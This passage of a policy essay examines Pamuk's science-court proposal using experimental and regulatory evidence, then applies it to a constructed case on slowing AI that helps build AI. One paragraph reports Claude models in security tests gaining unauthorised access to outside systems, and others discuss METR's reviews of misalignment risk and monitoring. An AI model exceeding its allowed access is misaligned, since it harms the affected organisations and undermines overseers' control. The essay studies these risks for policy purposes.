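His early experiments compared two existing kinds of procedure. In one, each party hired its own expert and could cross-examine the other's. In the other, the court appointed an expert whom nobody could cross-examine. Participants recruited online read about a case and rated the procedure for accuracy and legitimacy on seven-point scales. Legitimacy included whether people had a voice and received respect. A sample of 142 people who read about a civil case and a separate sample of 55 who read about a criminal case both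 rated the hired experts' procedure as more legitimate than accurate and the court expert's procedure as more accurate than legitimate. A further 241 people rated the court expert's procedure higher for accuracy (5.14 against 4.40) and the hired experts' procedure higher for legitimacy (4.70 against 4.30).

Sevier then tested his own court. He asked 280 people to read about a lawsuit over a blood-pressure drug, with each person seeing one of four procedures. The last two experiments both used their answers:

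| Procedure | Preference | Perceived accuracy | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court appoints the expert, parties cross-examine | 6.05 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| Each party hires any expert, parties cross-examine | 4.04 | 4.23 | 4.78 |
| Each party hires an expert from a vetted pool, parties cross-examine | 4.31 | 4.32 | 4.75 |
| Court appoints the expert, no cross-examination | 5.02 | 5.09 | 3.82 |

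Cross-examination seems to have helped. Among the procedures with a court-appointed expert, the one that allowed it scored 1.42 points higher for legitimacy and about half a point higher for accuracy. That is encouraging for Pamuk, but her court, as Stern describes it, would also have each side recruit its own experts, and participants thought such procedures were the least accurate. Having the parties choose from a vetted pool barely helped. The results therefore favour the version Pamuk describes in interviews, in which the court invites the scientists.

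These findings apply only loosely to Pamuk's proposal. Participants read a short description and imagined themselves as possible litigants, which is different from watching a hearing about national policy. The descriptions varied who chose the expert and whether anyone could cross-examine, so the experiments do not show what a jury adds. Most importantly, Sevier measured whether people thought a procedure was accurate, not whether it led to correct verdicts.

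### Court-like hearings in regulation

Evidence from real disputes is less favourable to the adversarial hearing. Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, compares four cases in which US agencies had to judge disputed science and concludes that negotiation works better. She argues that people who negotiate over evidence tend to move towards agreement on what it means, while opponents with money or ideology at stake keep attacking each other's claims. None of her cases involved a citizen jury.

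Pamuk's clearest example of success concerns sulfites, which restaurants and shops used to stop food from discolouring. After reports of severe allergic reactions and some deaths, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked an expert panel for a review. The panel's draft recommended warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and scientists, the panel decided that labels would not protect sensitive people everywhere. It recommended banning sulfites on some foods, such as fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA agreed, and nobody seriously opposed the decision.

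The dispute over Alar, a chemical that regulates plant growth, went badly. EPA staff concluded that it posed a significant cancer risk and should be taken off the market. A panel of outside scientists, acting much like judges, rejected all the animal studies behind that conclusion. The EPA felt it could only ask the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for more tests, which appeared to confirm the danger. Environmentalists suspected the panel of siding with industry. One group published its own risk assessment, and Uniroyal withdrew the product under consumer pressure.

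Jasanoff's third case, the air-quality standard for ozone, is a better comparison because the same agency tried both approaches. In the late 1970s the EPA insisted that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy matter on which its scientific advisers had no say, and it ended up in court. In a later review it consulted its advisers repeatedly and let them discuss the definition, and they came to support its approach. The EPA had also improved its risk assessment by then, as Jasanoff acknowledges, so the better outcome cannot be credited to consultation alone.

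The ozone case supports Pamuk's view that a court should consider facts and values together. The sulfite case fits her proposal less well, because the panel considered public concerns and changed its advice without a contest between two sides. The Alar case is weaker evidence against her court than it first appears. Part of the trouble was that environmentalists thought the judges were friends of industry, a charge that would be harder to make against citizens chosen by lot.

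Agreement among the experts also matters less in Pamuk's proposal, because the jurors decide. But Jasanoff's warning that adversarial hearings harden opinions and narrow the range of views still applies to the experts the jurors would hear. Jasanoff's evidence is limited, though, because she judges success mainly by whether people accepted the outcome, and with only four cases it is hard to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of how bitter each dispute already was.

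### What the government does with the verdict

Her remaining case shows that an agency can act without following an advisory verdict. The FDA set up a board of inquiry on the sweetener aspartame, with three scientists as judges. Other scientists gave evidence, and only scientists asked questions. Some commentators called it a science court, though others thought it was more like a seminar because nobody argued for a policy. The board was fairly good at identifying where scientists disagreed, which is some evidence that Pamuk's experts could do the same. It also concluded that only further testing could settle whether aspartame caused brain tumours, but the FDA approved the sweetener for certain tabletop uses without waiting for the tests.

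Stern worries that legislators could ignore Pamuk's jury just as easily. Pamuk would still not make its verdict binding. She told Democracy Paradox that nobody would have elected the jurors and that most citizens would have had no part in the decision. She told Levie that she did not want to disempower the wider public by giving a randomly chosen group so much power. Another reason for caution is the risk that a small jury will, by chance, have a majority whose views are unrepresentative of the public.

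She thinks an advisory verdict could still influence public opinion. If the jury agreed with most of the public, it would be obvious that the government was ignoring the majority. If the jury took a minority view, its verdict would strengthen the dissenters and give everyone else something to think about. She takes a hopeful view of France's citizens' convention on climate for similar reasons. Many of its measures did not become law, and President Macron broke his promise to bring all of them to the legislature. Pamuk told Levie that the convention nonetheless had a lot of impact, because its proposals went further than people expected. But she conceded that such bodies need stronger commitments from politicians to be more than "window dressing".

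Pamuk suggests that the government should have to consider every verdict and, if it declines one, hold another court. Refusal would then take more effort and be more visible. But a government that wants to leave things as they are may welcome the delay, and a second jury might give it the answer it wanted. If the public were evenly divided and neither hearing changed any minds, the second jury would be about as likely to disagree with the first as to agree with it. The rule's effect would also depend on what happened if both juries agreed and the government still refused. A stronger rule would set a deadline for the government to publish its reasons and, after a second identical verdict, require a recorded vote in the legislature.

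New evidence is a better reason to return to a question. Pamuk says a verdict is "for here and now" and leaves scientists free to go on arguing. She thinks Kantrowitz's scientist judges would have been more likely to shut down dissent, because they would have ruled on the science itself. She also expects some verdicts to calm the political conflict enough for officials to take account of later findings without another hearing. How long a verdict should stand would depend on the subject. A verdict on lockdowns might need review within weeks, while one on returning wolves to Yellowstone could last for years.

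## How the court could hear a dispute over AI risk

Pamuk ends her essay on scientific disagreement by listing artificial intelligence (AI) among the coming challenges that will call for "productive dissent". She also told Undark that governments should be able to put some lines of inquiry off-limits, provided the decision was collective. Her example was killer robots, which she thought might have no conceivable benefits. In *Politics and expertise*, a 2022 blog post named after her book, she argues for a democratic right to withdraw funding from some high-risk research, including work on lethal autonomous weapons. The people who would bear the risks, she writes, "must have a say in the decision".

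In *Risk and Fear* (2021), Pamuk makes the philosophical argument that a society may restrict research to prevent harm from its later use. It may even do so because the public is afraid, before there is enough evidence to establish the risk. People who want to halt research usually argue that it will lead to a technology's use, that this use would be seriously wrong, and that nobody should therefore do the research. Pamuk accepts that scientific uncertainty makes this hard to prove or disprove, and asks what a society may do in the meantime. To answer, she adapts the rules that protect people who take part in experiments to new technologies.

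Public fear is the more contentious ground, because people can fear harmless things and campaigners can encourage that fear. A science court would test whether the fear is justified, since someone would have to defend it against opposing experts.

Withdrawing public funding would do little to restrain AI, because private companies pay for the most advanced models. Restraining those companies would take a law. Neither Pamuk nor anyone else appears to have proposed a science court for AI risk, so using one this way would extend her plan. The nearest proposals have other aims. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac proposes that boards of randomly selected citizens govern the algorithms of large online platforms, which is far more power than Pamuk would give a jury. A proposal on Lawfare, a legal affairs website, would have AI companies build internal courts to interpret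 the rules they set for their models.

### A constructed case

The following case is constructed. Its evidence comes from real sources, but nobody has presented it to a science court.

Suppose petitioners collect enough signatures to ask the court whether the law should make a developer wait 90 days and pass an outside assessment before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The idea comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. His principles for legislation include outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The limit would be a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could extend. Amodei treats testing as a separate requirement, while the petitioners combine the two.

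The question would meet the requirement that scientists disagree. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), a policy article, lists loss of control over AI among the risks for which evidence is partial and experts make very different predictions.

Before the hearing, the two sides would have to agree on a test for "much stronger", because otherwise a company could always avoid the wait by calling its new model a small improvement. They would also have to define "helps build". Amodei points out that AI models have for years done mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, and that the danger he has in mind is a model that builds its successor without human involvement.

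The petitioners could begin with two reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

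The petitioners could argue that outside assessment is useful by citing Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found a fourth incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The court's staff, arguing against the law, could reply that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

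The staff could support their own case with the arguments of David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says of the fear of AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." He also calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to suit themselves, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime.

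The staff could add that waiting is a burden on developers and may achieve little. Anthropic has postponed its next model to January, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He stresses that this estimate is highly uncertain, and it generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one.

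### Three questions for the experts

The staff might ask an expert for the petitioners, "METR thought the risk from the current models was low, so why hold back their successors before anyone has shown that they are dangerous?" She could answer that METR gave the models' limited abilities as the main reason, and a much stronger model would not have those limits. The two sides would still disagree about the burden of proof. Tests of existing models cannot settle whether developers must show that a model is safe or the government must show that it isn't.

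The petitioners might ask an expert who prefers liability what good compensation is if a model does damage that nobody can reverse. The expert could reply that the threat of large damages makes companies careful in advance. Amodei wants to keep liability but denies that it is enough on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, arguing that the incentives do not line up. The value judgment is whether a company may expose people to a risk without their consent as long as it pays for any harm afterwards.

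A third question is, "How many patients may die for lack of a cure so that assessors can have three more months?" The question is fair. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The petitioners' expert could reply that medical researchers could use the new model during the wait, because the law would only stop it from being used to help build the next one. Any loss would come from the delay to later models. Some loss is still likely, and jurors would have to weigh it against a catastrophe that might never happen.

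### What the jury could decide

By recommending for or against the law, the jury would decide whether the extra safety is worth the delay. It could not decide whether a particular model is misaligned, how likely a catastrophe is, or how foreign developers would respond, but only whose evidence on those questions was good enough to act on.

Jurors could also help set the standard for passing the assessment. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposed blocking a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Experts should estimate whether a model could kill 50 people, but they have no special authority to decide whether 50 is the right number.

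As with the missile shield, the vote alone would not show why jurors voted as they did. Sacks's supporters would vote against the law, but so might people who think it is too weak. For example, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver must stop, not slow down. The court could ask jurors to record their reasons privately, then publish how many gave each reason along with the verdict.

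### Evidence and experts inside the companies

Most of the relevant evidence belongs to the companies that the law would restrict. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto their review, though it redacted nothing. Examples missing from the report's public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A jury that saw only the public version might therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

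The court would need the legal power to demand documents and let experts from both sides read the sensitive ones in private. It could copy a rule from the second review that let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the missing material. The drawbacks are that jurors would have to trust experts about evidence they could not see, which Pamuk's court is meant to avoid, and that more people would know the companies' secrets.

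In *Beyond Transparency*, a paper on algorithms that governments use, Pamuk argues that technical disclosures leave the public dependent on AI experts, who often work for the companies that built the systems. One of her examples is a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county was unusually open about the tool, but researchers disagreed about whether it was biased, and no democratic process took up their disagreement. Pamuk wants officials to justify a system's goals, trade-offs and effects in terms the public can understand. A science court could ask the same of an AI developer, for example by having it explain which results would make it stop and why it chose them.

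Many of the people who know the most powerful models best work for the companies that develop them. Excluding them would deprive the jury of their knowledge, so it would be better to call them and question them about their employer's interests. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests comparing the favourable opinions of an experiment's supporters with what they say in other settings. An Anthropic employee who testified that progress would be gradual could be asked about Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which lists as a limitation that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale". But companies may write fewer candid documents if they expect opponents to quote them in court.

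### Forecasts in place of data

Nobody has data on how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe, so experts estimate the probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the chance at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or sometimes far higher.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether structured argument could narrow such differences (Rosenberg and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical, and asked them to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. Participants expected the answer to one of their best questions to close the gap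 by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, at 40 and 30 per cent.

The project took place when AI models were much weaker, so its numbers are out of date. But it suggests that a few days of cross-examination would not get opposing experts to agree.

However, jurors may not have to choose between the forecasts. If the law removed a tenth of the risk, it would prevent a catastrophe in one case out of 50 on the worried group's forecast, and in about one out of 8,300 on the sceptics'. A juror who thought very little would be lost by waiting might support the law on both forecasts, while one who thought a great deal would be lost might support it only on the first. Each side should therefore have to estimate both how large the risk is and how much the law would reduce it.

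The court could also require experts to make predictions about the next year or two and disclose how their earlier predictions turned out. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, forecasters with strong records expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. Such records are useful, but someone who predicts test scores well may still be wrong about catastrophes, and jurors might give these records too much weight.

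According to Stern's review in Issues in Science and Technology, Pamuk counts AI among the fields in which further research often increases uncertainty. The assessors might therefore be less sure after 90 days, even though they would know more.

### Models that change before the verdict

METR's second review, published on 5 November 2026, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. The gap of 113 days is longer than the proposed wait. The reviewers did not start in July, so the gap does not show how long an assessment takes. But a jury asked about a particular model could easily find that a newer one had replaced it.

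The court should therefore hear cases about lasting rules, as in the constructed case, and give each verdict an expiry date. It could also name events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a model passing an agreed test of research ability. The drawback is that an agency would have to apply the rule to models the jury had never heard of. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls about blocking models are hard to avoid, given the state of risk assessment. The agency would make those calls, so the jury would have less control than its verdict suggests.

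### Risks that cross borders

A national jury can advise only its own government. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and the staff could make the same argument against waiting. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement.

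An American jury on a global risk would also fall short of Pamuk's own principle that the people who bear a risk must have a say, because it would leave out most of them. Several countries could hold juries on the same question with the same evidence, or one jury could draw members from all of them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that broad representation on an international commission on AI may make meaningful consensus harder to reach. Consensus matters less for a jury that votes by majority, but joint hearings would still be slow and expensive, and some governments would not let citizens speak freely.

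An easier change would be to let the jury attach a condition to its verdict, such as supporting a delay only if China adopts a similar one. The government could then use the verdict in negotiations, though it could also use the condition as an excuse to do nothing.

### More than two camps

The dispute has at least three camps. Sacks wants no approval regime, Amodei wants a short wait, and Lifland wants companies to pause AI research while the United States seeks an agreement with China. If the court heard only two sides, jurors who agreed with a third would have no policy to vote for.

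The court could let all three present a case and have the jury compare the policies in pairs. Suppose five of thirteen jurors prefer no wait, four prefer 90 days and four prefer a pause. If everyone likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite, the middle policy, a 90-day wait, beats no wait by eight votes to five and a pause by nine to four, so it wins whatever the order of the votes.

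This doesn't work if the four who want a pause think a short wait is the worst choice, perhaps because it gives up some of the lead over China without making AI safe. If the four who favour 90 days prefer a pause to no wait, each policy loses to one of the others, as with climate policies A, B and C. The court would have to report that no policy had won outright. A hearing with three sides would also take longer, and two of them might ally against the third.

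### Trials and citizens' panels on AI

People have tried parts of this procedure on AI. *Trial of an AI* (2019) describes a mock public trial about self-driving cars in which each party could call an AI expert to clarify technical points. The organisers wanted to ask if society would accept unintentional harm from a robot, which is the kind of value judgment Pamuk wants citizens to make. But their main aim was to inform the public, not to advise a government. On the podcast Doom Debates, Shapira hosted a debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball on whether to ban artificial superintelligence. The debate had two clear sides but no randomly chosen jury.

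Citizens' panels have selected their members at random but have not held adversarial hearings. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. Neither this panel nor the later Brussels jury on electricity shows how well an adversarial hearing would work.

A different model would leave the experts to look for common ground. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading AI research conference organize this effort and learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The paper acknowledges that most AI researchers have no experience building consensus, and it calls for a process that brings out debate and uncertainty. Such a body could tell jurors at the start how specialist opinion is divided, though it could not settle for them how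 long a wait is worthwhile.
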